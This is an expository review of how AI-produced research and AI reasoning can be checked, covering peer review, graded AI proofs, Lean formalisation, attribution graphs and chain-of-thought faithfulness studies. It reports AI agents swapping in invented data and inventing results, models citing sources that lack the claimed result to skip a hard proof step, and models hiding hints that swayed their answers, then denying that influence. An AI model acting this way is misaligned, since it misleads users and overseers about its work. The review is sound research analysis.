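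Lee, Szegda and colleagues (2026), in *Jagged AI in Scientific Peer Review*, compared human and AI reviews of 72 human-written data-analysis projects. Graduate students at the University of Michigan had written the projects for a statistics course. The human reviewers were other students on the course, who had relevant training but were not established specialists. About five of them reviewed each project, and the instructor checked their comments and added his own. Four versions of Anthropic's Claude Code, each with different instructions, reviewed the same reports and could read and run the code.

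Each version found about a third of the issues people had raised, and all four missed the same 271. Of these, 79 concerned the argument or narrative, 77 the interpretation of statistics, 60 presentation, 40 ways to improve the model, and 15 the subject matter or the origin of the data.

In one project, students plotted how well their model fitted the data at different values of one parameter, readjusting the others each time. The curve was flat, and they blamed a failed search or an irregular surface. According to the human review, a flat curve can appear even when the search works perfectly, because a change in one parameter can cancel a change in another, so the data don't determine the parameter's value. An AI reviewer could confirm that the code computed such a curve correctly and still miss this explanation.

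The AI reviewers were better at finding errors in the code. In one epidemic model, the number of people losing immunity should have depended on how many had recovered, but the code used the number currently infected. All four versions of the AI reviewer caught this error, which the human reviewers missed. Lee and colleagues say human reviewers typically do not read and run source code, which was available for every project.

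The figure of 271 is less reliable than it looks. AI agents decided whether a human comment and an AI comment described the same issue. The researchers checked a sample of the matches and judged 7.4 percent of them wrong, but they report no similar check of the unmatched comments. In one project, a human reviewer suspected that part of the model fitted badly and the AI reviewers identified the faulty variable behind it, yet the matching agents counted these as separate issues. Some of the 271 were also requests for things like figure captions, which require little expertise.

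### What logs and code cannot settle

Logs and code are good evidence of what a system ran, but someone has to find the relevant part. The agent in the NeurIPS study ran hundreds of experiments, and Kirgis and colleagues warn that they may have been more likely to notice failures they expected. Some of the researchers were already known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself rapidly. They published the records for one of the two questions but withheld the detailed log for the other because the original paper was still confidential.

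Records can also be incomplete. Five of AutoResearchClaw's 15 programs crashed in the audit because they depended on files missing from the rerun, so failure to reproduce a score does not prove that it was misreported. Luo and colleagues add that some forms of misuse may never appear in a log.

Parts of a log are also explanations written by a language model. When Agent Laboratory replaced the dataset with an invented one, it logged faster training or prototyping as the reason. The code confirms the replacement, but the stated reason may be no more faithful than any other post-hoc explanation. In the NeurIPS experiment, helper agents invented or misrepresented results five times. The main agent caught these errors because it had been instructed to double-check the helpers' work.

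Sometimes the missing fact lies outside the project. One of the Michigan projects modelled an epidemic in which cases suddenly jumped. A human reviewer searched the news and found that a testing facility near Atlanta had reported a week's backlog of about 12,000 cases in one day, which was the likely cause. The AI reviewers had no internet access and could not have learned this from the code.

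## AI-written mathematical proofs before expert referees

Many faults in AI-written research papers show up only in logs and code that readers rarely see. In a mathematical proof, all the evidence is in the argument on the page and the published results it cites, so anyone with enough knowledge can in principle check every step. For a research problem, though, few people have that knowledge, and checking the proof may take them days.

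### OpenAI's ten attempts at the first batch

In the First Proof project, mathematicians give AI systems problems that the mathematicians have solved but not yet published. Abouzaid, Blumberg and colleagues (2026) released the first ten, all from their own research, in *First Proof* in February 2026. Anyone could work on them for a week with any AI system. The organisers set no rules for taking part and did not grade the answers. According to The Sociable's *OpenAI submitted models to the hardest math test yet for AI*, GPT-5.2 Pro and Gemini 3.0 Deep Think wrote confident proofs for all ten problems in the organisers' own trials, and two of the proofs held up under expert review.

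OpenAI ran an unreleased model on all ten problems and posted its attempts on 14 February. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote that, based on expert feedback, at least six had a high chance of being correct, including the proof for problem 2. Six days later, OpenAI reduced the number to five in *Our First Proof submissions* (2026). The organisers' commentary and further analysis by other mathematicians had convinced it that the proof for problem 2 contained an error, which experts had evidently missed in their early reading.

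The other five are not clean evidence of what the model can do alone, because OpenAI's staff sometimes suggested that it retry a promising strategy, asked it to expand parts of a proof after experts had commented, and chose the best of several attempts for some problems. The company acknowledged that a properly controlled evaluation would have been cleaner. The Harvard Mathematics Department reports that the organisers found some of the first-batch solutions nearly impossible to vet and could not always tell how much of the work people had done.

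### Thirty referees and four grades

For *First Proof Second Batch*, Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues (2026) ran every test themselves and recruited referees. They asked mathematicians in a range of fields for problems that needed an unusual idea and that the contributor could prove in at most eight pages. Contributors could not submit a problem whose proof had appeared online, and they could discuss their problems with an AI system only through a service that kept no data. In April, the contributors tried the problems on several models, including Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.7, with a limit of 30 minutes. The organisers dropped two problems that followed quickly from published results, and the models solved none of the remaining ten. Because some AI systems had already failed to solve these problems, the results of the organisers' own tests probably understate how often AI can prove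 a typical result of this length.

Four systems took part. OpenAI's ChatGPT 5.5 Pro received a single prompt for each problem. The other three were harnesses, programs that call a public model many times and combine its answers. ProofCouncil came from ETH Zürich and Aarhus University, Moonshot from the University of California, Los Angeles, and Momus from Princeton. ProofCouncil and Moonshot relied mainly on the same OpenAI model, and Momus on Gemini 3.1 Pro. A technical fault stopped ProofCouncil from answering problem 6, which left 39 solutions.

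Thirty specialists, three per problem, met at Harvard in June to grade the solutions. Two or three referees read each solution, which was labelled with an animal's name to hide which system had written it. The possible grades were essentially flawless, minor revisions, major revisions and reject, and the first two counted as a pass. The organisers told referees to choose minor over major revisions if they would trust a mathematician in the field to repair the error without another review. The table is based on the editors' final decisions.

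| System | Essentially flawless | Minor revisions | Major revisions | Rejected | Cost of the run |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProofCouncil | 2 | 4 | 1 | 2 | $3,186 |
| Moonshot | 1 | 4 | 1 | 4 | $4,799 |
| ChatGPT 5.5 Pro | 2 | 3 | 1 | 4 | $117 |
| Momus | 0 | 1 | 0 | 9 | $1,014 |

Seven of the ten problems received at least one passing solution, and 17 of the 39 solutions passed. Abouzaid and colleagues conclude that a harness can improve on its base model at substantial cost. The evidence for this is thin, since ProofCouncil passed one more problem than ChatGPT 5.5 Pro at 27 times the cost, and Moonshot passed the same number at 41 times the cost. Momus's developers say timeouts corrupted its run, so its score may not reflect its design.

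A pass is weak evidence of good scholarship, because the organisers ruled that a correct and comprehensible solution had to be graded minor revisions or better, however bad its citations were. Problem 2, contributed by Richard Schwartz, was a variant of a question about paper Möbius bands that he had already answered in print. Three systems solved the variant by adapting his proof. ProofCouncil followed parts of it line by line, down to the labels B, T, D and H, and never cited it. The editors wrote that a journal would probably have rejected such a submission immediately. Referees found missing or faulty references in more than half of the 39 solutions, even though the harnesses tried to check their citations.

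No system made substantial progress on problem 4, which concerns how much a map between four-dimensional boxes must stretch areas. The best attempt, by ProofCouncil, went somewhat beyond the existing literature but lacked the main new idea in the human proof. ProofCouncil stated clearly that it had not proved the result.

### The hardest step

Across the reports, Abouzaid and colleagues noticed that AI systems tended to work out routine steps in meticulous detail and pass over the most difficult one. The systems sometimes wrote that the difficult step followed from "standard arguments", and sometimes cited papers that did not contain the claim. This can easily mislead a non-specialist, because most of the proof is correct and the reader can confirm the easy parts.

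All four of the solutions by ChatGPT 5.5 Pro that the editors rejected have this fault:

- For problem 3, on sums of random quantities, it based the proof on two lemmas that its sources do not contain. A slightly weaker version of one of them would settle a form of a conjecture that is still open.
- For problem 4, it quoted a theorem from an earlier paper by the problem's contributor, Larry Guth. The theorem was essentially the statement that ChatGPT had to prove, and Guth's paper contains nothing like it.
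- For problem 5, it quoted a real result in a stronger form than the source supports.
- For problem 8, on structures called matroids, it spent a long time on easy material. At the crucial step it wrote a vague paragraph that appealed to standard arguments and cited important works with no bearing on the claim.

The prompt, which OpenAI supplied, may have encouraged this. It asked for "either complete proofs or careful citations" for every intermediate statement and told the model not to return until it had a complete proof. A model that could not prove a step could therefore appear to comply by citing something. ProofCouncil made a similar mistake on problem 8, where it presented a crucial claim as a published fact. The referees spent a lot of time on the claim and concluded that it was probably true but would take substantial work to prove. They debated whether to reject the solution or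 ask for major revisions.

Such a gap can look small on the page, as it does in Problem 5. The problem concerns an equation that can describe the temperature along a thin rod whose ends stay at zero. Heat spreads along the rod, random disturbances affect every part of it, and an extra push acts wherever the temperature is exactly zero. The problem is to determine whether the rod can have more than one long-run pattern, meaning a set of probabilities for its possible states that doesn't change over time.

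ChatGPT correctly showed that one such pattern exists. To rule out a second, it had to establish that from *every* starting state, the rod ends up only in states that are possible under the known pattern. It called this the "key point" and took it from a published result, but according to the referee, that result covers only *almost every* starting state. In mathematics, "almost every" allows exceptions whose total probability is zero, and here the known pattern determines the probabilities.

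An invented example shows why the missing word matters. A fly wanders at random in a house with two sealed rooms. One long-run pattern makes every spot in the left room equally likely and gives the right room a probability of zero. Under this pattern, the fly stays in the left room from almost every starting point, because starting points in the right room have probability zero. But a fly that starts in the right room stays there, and that room has its own long-run pattern. The "almost every" statement is true even though the house has two patterns, so it can't show that there is only one.

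To catch the error, a reader had to compare the wording with the cited work and know why the difference mattered. Checking only that the work existed and dealt with the right subject would have revealed nothing wrong. The editors remarked that a non-expert would have trouble isolating the error. All three referees recommended rejection.

ProofCouncil solved the same problem by proving the difficult part. It used a recent technique called the stochastic sewing lemma to estimate the effect of the push at zero in detail. It then showed that from any starting state, the rod reaches only states that are also possible for a simpler rod without the push, and concluded that there is at most one long-run pattern. The human contributors had needed four to five weeks and used a different approach, with a somewhat weaker intermediate result. ProofCouncil's new approach impressed the three referees, who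 all rated the solution essentially flawless.

Abouzaid and colleagues planned a third batch for August to October 2026, but its results do not seem to be public yet. The second-batch results are for models that were public in May 2026, and OpenAI has since announced much stronger results from models it has not released.

### What a formal proof checks

Because specialists are scarce, mathematicians also use a method that doesn't require a referee to check each step. They or an AI system rewrite the proof in Lean, a programming language for mathematics. Lean's kernel, a small program at its core, then accepts or rejects the rewritten proof. This formal version of the argument makes missing steps visible.

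A simple theorem shows what the kernel does. The formal file defines a whole number n as "even" if n = k + k for some whole number k, and states that if m and n are even, so is m + n. In the proof, m = a + a and n = b + b, and the author proposes a + b as the k for m + n.

1. The kernel checks that every expression makes sense, for example that the plus sign joins two numbers.
2. It replaces "even" with its definition. The task is now to find a whole number k for which m + n = k + k.
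3. It checks that the proposed k, which is a + b, is a whole number.
4. It checks that (a + a) + (b + b) = (a + b) + (a + b), tracing each rearrangement back to rules of addition that already have proofs.
5. It confirms that what the author has proved is exactly what the file states.

In Lean, an author can't skip a step by writing "by standard arguments", because the kernel accepts the step only if the arguments are present. An author can still mark a gap with a placeholder or assume an extra axiom, but a reviewer can find both by having Lean list everything the theorem assumes.

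The kernel cannot check whether the definitions and the statement mean what a reader thinks they mean. Suppose the file defined "even" by n = k + k + k. The same proof with one more term in each sum would pass, and the file would still state that the sum of two even numbers is even, but the theorem would be about multiples of three. Nothing in Lean connects the label "even" to the ordinary word. This is the same representation mismatch as in the example of the mole with an "irregular" border, but here every step of the reasoning is correct. Lean's conventions can cause subtler errors. For natural numbers in Lean, 3 − 5 equals 0, so a formula copied from a textbook may state something different. If a theorem's conditions contradict each other, the kernel will accept a proof of any conclusion.

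The second batch contained a real case of a wrong definition, written in prose rather than Lean. Problem 10 asked for a proof that certain algebras have a property called proper proximality. Momus made up a definition of the property and cited a paper written before mathematicians had defined it for general algebras of this kind. A referee called the definition "plainly wrong" and the strategy unrelated to the problem. If someone had written that definition in Lean and followed it with valid steps, the kernel would have accepted the proof. Only a specialist who knows what proper proximality means would see that the proof concerns something else.

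### A verified proof that differs from the paper

A formal proof can also address the right problem without supporting the accompanying text. On 8 September 2026, OpenAI announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, which asks whether the equations of fluid motion always have well-behaved solutions. Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems* reports that OpenAI's model worked for about 88 hours on the solution and another 17 on formalisation and verification. The paper came with a Lean proof, which gave mathematicians a reason to spend time on a difficult text.

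A month later, a team led by Anders Hansen at the University of Cambridge showed that the Lean proof does not match the argument in the paper. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* reports that Hansen does not expect the mismatch to be fatal, because he thinks the Lean code reflects a solution. OpenAI says its models may have found two distinct proofs.

Hansen accepts the formal statement, so this is not strictly a misformalised problem. If Hansen is right, the theorem is true and Lean has confirmed an argument for it, but not the one published in the paper. This matters to anyone trying to learn from the paper, because a mathematician who doubts a step in it can't use the Lean certificate to resolve that doubt.

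Having the same model write both the prose proof and its formal version brings another risk. OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* describes results from August 2026 for which people and a model prepared the manuscripts together, and the model then formalised each argument. If a model misreads a problem, it can put the same misreading into the prose and the Lean file, so their agreement doesn't show that the proof addresses the right problem. A mathematician still has to confirm that each formal statement matches the open problem (SiliconANGLE, 2026).

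Lean does not check credit or novelty either. One of the ten results answered a long-standing question in algebra by establishing that some group lacks a property called soficity. Francesco Fournier-Facio, a group theorist at Cambridge, told Scientific American that the result had stunned him until he examined it as he would a human's work. He and his colleagues then found it less novel than it first appeared.

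### OpenAI's 722 manuscripts

On 6 October 2026, OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts with claimed full or partial solutions to open problems across mathematics and theoretical computer science. One unreleased model produced most of the manuscripts, which are sorted into 372 groups of related results. The Indian Express' *OpenAI releases 372 groups of math results from unreleased frontier AI model* reports that OpenAI had given the model about 4,000 problems. If each group answers one problem, OpenAI published manuscripts on about 9 percent of those problems.

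Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) reports repository figures showing that about 42 percent of the main results have a Lean proof. If each manuscript has one main result, that is roughly 300 of the 722. Fakti.bg's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems* cites a company representative as saying that about half of the results had appeared without full verification. The two figures may count different things, and OpenAI has promised to keep adding formal proofs. On either figure, about half or more of the results were initially supported only by prose that nobody outside the company had checked.

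OpenAI withdrew three of its 722 manuscripts within a day of releasing them. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) explains that a sign error invalidated an argument in one of them and a construction that the other two relied on. The company also revised 14 others, repairing proofs, correcting claims and clarifying hypotheses. Infobae, citing *Scientific American*, reports that experts found the sign error, while Fakti.bg reports that OpenAI credits its own internal audit.

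The blogger thezvi (2026), in *New Math from OpenAI*, notes that the three withdrawn manuscripts came from a cluster without Lean proofs. This fits what Lean should do, since its kernel would reject a step that depended on a wrong sign. But it is weak statistical evidence, because all three failed through the same error, and if 58 percent of results had no Lean proof, a single error would occur among them more often than not. thezvi also argues that OpenAI's verification must be fairly good, since many mathematicians would love to find a mistake and had found few. This is reasonable for the most famous results, which many people examined at once, but less convincing for hundreds of specialised papers a few days after their release.

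Other mathematicians' reports suggest outside review has covered only part of the collection. Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026) reports that Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London looked at 30 manuscripts in number theory, his field, and found seven relevant and only one formally verified. He said acceptance would take time. Alex Townsend of Cornell University thought OpenAI should have announced the verified manuscripts first. Andrew Sutherland of MIT expects most of the results to prove correct or repairable but some of the proofs to contain errors, possibly serious ones. The three withdrawals are therefore a minimum count of flawed papers, and nobody yet has a reliable error rate for the whole set.

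Sutherland also wants OpenAI to publish the problems its model failed to solve. That would help reviewers judge the unverified proofs. If the model often wrote convincing proofs that the company later found to be wrong, a convincing new one deserves less trust than if the model usually admitted failure.

Some of the texts are too hard to follow for specialists to review well. Melissa Lee, a mathematician at Monash University, writes in Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026) that a senior colleague found the paper on one of his favourite problems unintelligible and told her that, as a journal editor, he would have thrown it away. She also asked GPT-5.6 Sol about the release, and its answer described at least one of the prominent results as "a serious hallucination". That is poor evidence against the result, because a model can produce an equally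 fluent argument against a correct proof or for a wrong one. Roland Bauerschmidt of New York University described some of the manuscripts as AI slop, while Hector Pasten of the Pontifical Catholic University of Chile thought the ones he had read were better at citing other people's work.

Outsiders can't check the proof of one later result. On 26 October, OpenAI said its model had proved the existence of Yang–Mills theory, the mathematical framework behind much of particle physics. *Hindustan Times* reports that the company kept the 1,147-page proof private while a committee of five physicists decided what to do with it. The committee said it wanted to be convinced that the proof was correct before releasing it.

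## How a model says it adds two numbers, and how it does

The published argument and the Lean proof for OpenAI's Navier–Stokes result may be two different proofs of one theorem. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic, 2025) reports a similar mismatch in a much simpler piece of mathematics, the sum 36 + 59. The researchers traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model released in October 2024, arrives at 95, and also asked the model how it had got the answer.

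Claude described the method that children learn at school: add 6 and 9 to get 15, carry the 1, then add 3, 5 and 1 to get 9. The steps are correct, and a teacher would accept them as an explanation of why the answer is 95. But the trace of the model's internal activity shows a different procedure.

### Two paths to 95

To add 36 and 59, the model runs two calculations in parallel. One estimates the size of the sum, adding something near 36 to something near 60 to get a total near 92. The other works out only the last digit, which is 5 because the two numbers end in 6 and 9. The model then combines the results to get 95, the number ending in 5 that is closest to 92. Numbers ending in 5 are ten apart, so the estimate only has to fall within 5 of the true sum.

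The trace shows no step that carries a 1. The 9 in the tens place comes from the estimate of the sum's size, which Claude's explanation leaves out. The explanation is partly right, because the model does seem to have memorised the addition table for single digits, as many people have.

Claude gave its answer in one word before anyone asked for the method, so the explanation is post-hoc. Lindsey and colleagues repeated the trace on that conversation and found that the same two paths led to the answer, 95. In their account, the model learned to explain addition by imitating explanations in its training text and learned to add through a separate process of adjustment that rewarded correct predictions, so nothing forced its explanation to match its method.

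Checking the arithmetic cannot expose the gap between the model's explanation and the method it uses, even for a mathematician, because the arithmetic is right. Exposing the gap took a different representation, a diagram of the model's internal computation.

### Building an attribution graph

*Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) explains how to make the diagram, which is called an attribution graph. A single unit in a language model, called a neuron, often responds to several unrelated things, so a reader learns little from a list of active neurons. The researchers therefore train a substitute made of units called features to reproduce what the neurons do, with a penalty for having many features active at once. Many of the features respond to one recognisable thing, such as a number ending in 6.

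The substitute for Claude 3.5 Haiku has 30 million features, of which about 235 are active at each token. Researchers usually label a feature by reading passages of text that activate it. Addition allowed a more exact method, so they ran all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99 and plotted which ones activated each feature.

They then draw a graph for one prompt, with an arrow from each active feature to the later features it affects. The size of an arrow is:

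contribution of feature A to feature B = activity of A × strength of the connection from A to B

A feature adds up its incoming contributions and becomes active if the total passes a threshold. Where the features fail to reproduce the original neurons, the researchers add the difference as an "error node", which has no interpretation. Finally, they remove the weak arrows and group related features by hand.

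This arithmetic also explains why the graph contains features for pairs of digits, such as "ends in 6 plus ends in 9". A feature for "the sum is 5" that took its input directly from the two numbers would have to be active on 1 + 4 and 2 + 3. But 1 + 3 and 2 + 4 use the same first numbers and the same second numbers, so their combined contributions equal those of the first two sums. If the first two sums both pass the threshold, at least one of the other two must too, even though neither equals 5. The model therefore needs an intermediate step that recognises particular pairs.

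### Testing the graph on the real model

An attribution graph describes the substitute model, so it is only a hypothesis about Claude. To test it, researchers change a group of features in the real model and check whether the effects match the graph's arrows. When Ameisen and colleagues reversed the activity of the "ends in 6" features, the last-digit path broke down, the estimate of size stayed mostly intact, and the model answered 98. When they reversed the features for the approximate size of the two numbers, the estimate broke down but the last-digit path kept working.

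The 98 is weak evidence against carrying on its own. It is what the model would give if both numbers ended in 9, but a child who carries and misreads 36 as 39 would also get 98. The researchers could also disrupt each path without disrupting the other, which is stronger evidence because schoolbook addition gives no reason to expect it. Reversing the "ends in 9" features produced 91, although the same logic predicts 92, and Ameisen and colleagues advise against reading much into the exact digits.

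Another test used a prompt that does not look like addition. The feature for 6 plus 9 was active when the model predicted the year in a citation of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. The journal's volume numbers count up from 1959, and 1959 + 36 is 1995. When Lindsey and colleagues swapped in the feature for 9 plus 9, the predicted year changed to 1998. That result would be hard to explain if the label "6 plus 9" were wrong.

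### What the graph leaves out

Lindsey and colleagues say that their graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and that they published the successes. Addition is also an unusually favourable case, because researchers can plot every feature over every possible sum. Even so, the team mislabelled some features at first, when they had only text examples. For example, they mistook a "6 plus 9" feature for one that meant "the sum ends in 5". Labels for vaguer subjects, such as grounds for refusing a request, are probably less reliable.

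The method also doesn't explain why the model draws on particular earlier words at each step, which for some questions is the part worth explaining. Ameisen and colleagues asked a model when the Second World War ended and offered 1945 as option B. The graph traced the answer "B" to a feature that marks text following the letter B, but didn't show how the model had picked out 1945. Error nodes can also hide a mechanism, and by default the graph omits features that have been switched off, even when switching them off affects the answer.

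The interventions are also coarse. The researchers usually changed whole groups of features and reported the layer where the change had the largest effect. The substitute's predictions also grew much less accurate many layers after a change. The two paths for addition look well supported, but the graph simplifies a small model that is now two years old, and it may miss other paths.

### Hints that change an answer

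Lindsey and colleagues also traced a case where the chain of thought came before the answer. They gave Claude a problem that required it to find the cosine of 23,423, which it cannot work out directly, and then multiply by 5. They also told it that the user had worked out the answer by hand and got 4. According to the graph, Claude divided 4 by 5 and presented the result, 0.8, as the cosine. When the researchers suggested a different final answer, Claude's reasoning ended at that answer instead. On a problem that needed the square root of 0.64, the graph showed that Claude did the calculation, and wrong suggestions did not change the result. Whether a model's chain of thought is faithful can depend on whether it is able to do the step it describes.

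Most researchers can't trace features in commercial models, so they look for this behaviour from outside. They ask a question and record the answer. They ask it again with a cue that favours a different answer, such as a remark that a Stanford professor would choose option B. If the model switches to B, they check whether its chain of thought mentions the professor:

disclosure rate = switched answers whose text mentions the cue ÷ all switched answers

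Turpin, Michael and colleagues established the method in *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023). In one test, they gave models worked examples in which the correct option was always A. The models, which wrote step-by-step reasoning only because the prompt asked for it, shifted towards A and gave other reasons for their answers. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Chen, Benton and colleagues tested two models trained to reason at length, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek R1, by putting six types of hint into questions from two standard benchmarks. When they used a hint, Claude disclosed it 25 percent of the time and R1 39 percent. *Lie to Me* (2026) treats this design as the closest precedent for its own.

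For *Can We Trust AI Explanations?*, Mehta (2026) ran 9,154 tests on 11 models in December 2025, using hints that always pointed to a wrong option. In the main experiment, the hint was either a tag marking the option as verified or a remark that a user who is usually correct believed it. When asked simply to think step by step, the models mentioned the hint in 20.7 percent of replies. GPT-5.2 did so in 2.0 percent and Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 48.5 percent. Telling the models that someone was monitoring their reasoning made no detectable difference.

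The 20.7 percent is not comparable with the rates from Chen and colleagues because it counts every reply, including those in which the model ignored the hint. Mehta's table of outcomes can be used to roughly separate those replies from the rest. Across the ordinary and monitored conditions, 3,008 replies did not mention the hint, and the model chose the hinted answer in only 382 of them. Most of these replies therefore left out a bad tip that the model had not followed, which is hardly a fault in an explanation. The 382 worrying cases make up 10 percent of all replies in those two conditions.

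### Forcing a model to disclose

Mehta also told the models to check for hints and report any they found. In the main experiment, every reply then counted as mentioning the hint. But with the same instruction and no hint in the question, 150 of 220 replies (68.2 percent) still counted as reporting one. In a further comparison, accuracy fell from 43.6 to 27.7 percent when the models received the instruction, and the share of answers that followed the misleading hint rose from 29.5 to 53.2 percent.

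If these results hold up, a developer can't fix the problem by demanding disclosure, because the model will report influences that did not exist. But the false-report figure is unreliable, because Mehta detected mentions by searching for words such as "hint" and "notice" without checking the results by hand. A reply that correctly said "I notice no hints" could count as a false report. The perfect disclosure rate has the same weakness. The conditions also used unmatched questions, so harder questions may explain part of the drop in accuracy.

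### Text that works without explaining

Writing a chain of thought makes a model's answers more accurate, even though the chain can omit what decided the answer. Levy and colleagues explain this by comparing the model to a person solving a problem on a whiteboard, whose memory is wiped every ten seconds and who can add one word before each wipe. The person would write whatever helped with the next ten seconds, and an observer might not be able to tell from those notes how the person solved the problem.

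They illustrate this with the Catalan numbers, a sequence that begins 1, 1, 2, 5, 14, 42. Each number after the first comes from multiplying earlier ones in pairs and adding the products, so 42 = 1×14 + 1×5 + 2×2 + 5×1 + 14×1. A program can write the sequence one number at a time, reading its own output before each step. It needs the earlier numbers to reach 42, but they don't show the multiplication. A second program could write only every other number and recompute the rest each time. A third could add 10 to each number when it writes and subtract 10 when it reads, so its notes would show 11, 11, 12, 15, 24, 52. All three would report the right answer, but a reader who took the third program's notes literally would get every number wrong.

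The first two programs show that useful notes can be incomplete, and the hint experiments confirm this for language models. The third shows that notes could mean something other than what they appear to mean, which would be a representation mismatch, but it doesn't show that this happens in language models. Levy and colleagues acknowledge that models learn from ordinary language and may be inclined to use words in roughly their ordinary sense. Their claim that reasoning text is not a faithful explanation is too strong as a general rule, because Lindsey and colleagues traced a square root calculation in which the text was faithful.

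### What an omitted hint does not prove

Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, object that hint experiments confuse an incomplete explanation with an unfaithful one. Any short text about a huge computation has to leave something out. They tested whether chains of thought that failed to mention a hint still affected the answer. In one test, they replaced the whole text with three dots, and if the answer changed, the text had been contributing to it. By this measure, more than 20 percent of the supposedly unfaithful texts affected the answer in many of the conditions. The highest figure among the small models was 60 percent.

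A second test separates two ways in which a hint can act. It can push the model towards an answer directly, or it can change the text, which then pushes the model. Zaman and Srivastava mixed and matched questions and texts to measure both:

direct effect = P(hinted answer | question with hint, original text) − P(hinted answer | plain question, original text)

indirect effect = P(hinted answer | plain question, text written under the hint) − P(hinted answer | plain question, original text)

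Suppose the model has a 5 percent chance of giving the hinted answer with the plain question and the original text. If adding the hint alone raises this to 25 percent, the direct effect is 20 points. If replacing the text alone with the text written under the hint raises it to 35 percent, the indirect effect is 30 points, even though that text never mentions the hint. With the professor's suggestion, the measured indirect effect was above zero for all three small models on all three sets of questions. With a tag that gave the answer away, the direct effect was generally larger, which fits the idea that the text was mostly justification added afterwards.

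This is good evidence that reasoning text often affects the answer, but that doesn't help the reader much. A model influenced by the professor may write a one-sided case for option B and then choose B because of that case, while the text still hides why the case was one-sided. *Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) requires a faithful chain of thought to be sufficient for the answer, necessary for it and complete, and points out that a text can be necessary while omitting information that mattered. Hint experiments test completeness, and the three dots test necessity.

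Zaman and Srivastava's other argument is weaker. They sampled many replies to each question and counted how often at least one mentioned the hint. For one model and the professor hint, this happened for close to 90 percent of questions when they sampled 16 replies. But a model that mentioned the hint in just 13 percent of its replies to every question would produce about the same result, and someone who read only one of its explanations would usually see no mention of the hint. The AI judge that checked texts for mentions of the hint was also poor. Only 36 percent of the mentions it reported were real, and it found only 31 percent of the real ones. The three-dots test gave similar results when the researchers kept only texts that contained none of the hint's words.

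The difficulty of the task probably matters too. Claude can add 36 and 59 while producing one token, so it doesn't need to write anything down. But the computation per token is limited, and Levy and colleagues cite theoretical work showing that writing out tokens lets a model solve problems too large for a single step. On those problems, some of the intermediate results have to pass through the text, so the text is more worth monitoring on hard tasks than on easy ones. Even then, a reader may see only the results and none of the work that produced them.

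### Asking a model about itself

After each reply, Mehta asked the model whether it had noticed a hint and whether the hint had influenced it. In the ordinary condition, the models said they had noticed it 99.4 percent of the time. Mehta concludes that they saw the hints and deliberately left them out. But the original question and its hint were still in the conversation, so a model could have looked for the hint when asked about it, and the wording of the follow-up question invited a yes. A yes shows that the model can find a hint when asked, not that it remembers how it reached its answer.

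Mehta's figures on denial are hard to reconcile. Only about 33 replies in the ordinary and monitored conditions failed to confirm the hint, yet the table of outcomes lists 317 in which the model followed a hint without mentioning it and then "denied" it. The numbers fit only if those models admitted seeing the hint but denied that it influenced them. On that reading, they denied its influence in 83 percent of the 382 worrying cases. Some of the denials may have been true, because a model can choose a wrong option without being influenced by a hint.

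There is better evidence that models can report what they will do. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) found that one model predicted another's behaviour more accurately when it had the other model's explanations. Claude's explanation that it carries the 1 would do very well on a test like that, because it correctly implies that Claude will answer 95 to this sum and 96 to 37 + 59. An explanation can therefore predict a model's answers very well and still be wrong about how the model computes them.

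Some reports do depend on the internal state they describe. Lindsey and colleagues found that Claude 3.5 Haiku has features for being unable to answer a question. These are active by default, and features for familiar people and subjects switch them off. The default features are part of the reason the model says it doesn't know who someone is. But a familiar name can switch them off even when the model lacks the fact in question. In one such case, Claude recognised a researcher's name and credited him with a paper he had not written.

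None of this evidence shows a model correctly describing its own calculation when the steps differ from the textbook method. Anyone who wants that description has to get it from the model's activations, by tracing features or by training a second model to describe the activations in words.

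## Machine-written descriptions of a model's internal activity

Attribution graphs take trained researchers to build and read. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained a language model to describe activations in ordinary prose. Anthropic published the method in May 2026, after using it in safety tests of Claude Opus 4.6. The descriptions read like reports of what Claude was thinking, but another language model wrote them, so they may be as unreliable as any other fluent explanation.

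### From an activation to text and back

A natural language autoencoder (NLA) consists of two language models that start as copies of the model under study. The verbaliser receives one activation in place of a word in its prompt and writes a few short paragraphs about it. The reconstructor receives only those paragraphs and tries to reproduce the activation. Nobody has a correct description to mark the text against, so the researchers measure how close the reconstruction comes:

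loss = average of ‖original activation − reconstructed activation‖²

To calculate the part between the bars, subtract one list of numbers from the other, square each difference and add up the squares. The fraction of variance explained (FVE) compares the loss with the error from always guessing the average activation:

FVE = 1 − loss ÷ average of ‖original activation − mean activation‖²

Perfect reconstruction gives an FVE of 1, and guessing the average gives 0.

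In this invented example, each activation has two numbers, though real ones have thousands. The activation is (1, 0) after a passage on Korea's Joseon dynasty and (0, 1) after a cake recipe. The mean is (0.5, 0.5), and each activation's squared distance from it is 0.25 + 0.25 = 0.5. The verbaliser writes "Korean court history, mentions King Sejong" for the first and "baking instructions" for the second. The reconstructor turns these texts into (0.8, 0.2) and (0.3, 0.6). The squared errors are 0.04 + 0.04 = 0.08 and 0.09 + 0.16 = 0.25, so the loss is their mean, 0.165, and the FVE is 1 − 0.165 ÷ 0.5 = 0.67.

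An untrained copy of Claude writes nonsense when given an activation as input, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues began with summaries. They cut off passages of text at random points and asked Claude Opus 4.5 what a language model would be "thinking about" at each cut. The verbaliser learned to write these summaries from the activations, and the reconstructor learned to produce the activations from the summaries. This typically gave an FVE of 0.3 to 0.4. Because of this training, the verbaliser started by imitating one model's guesses about another, which the researchers acknowledge introduces unknown biases.

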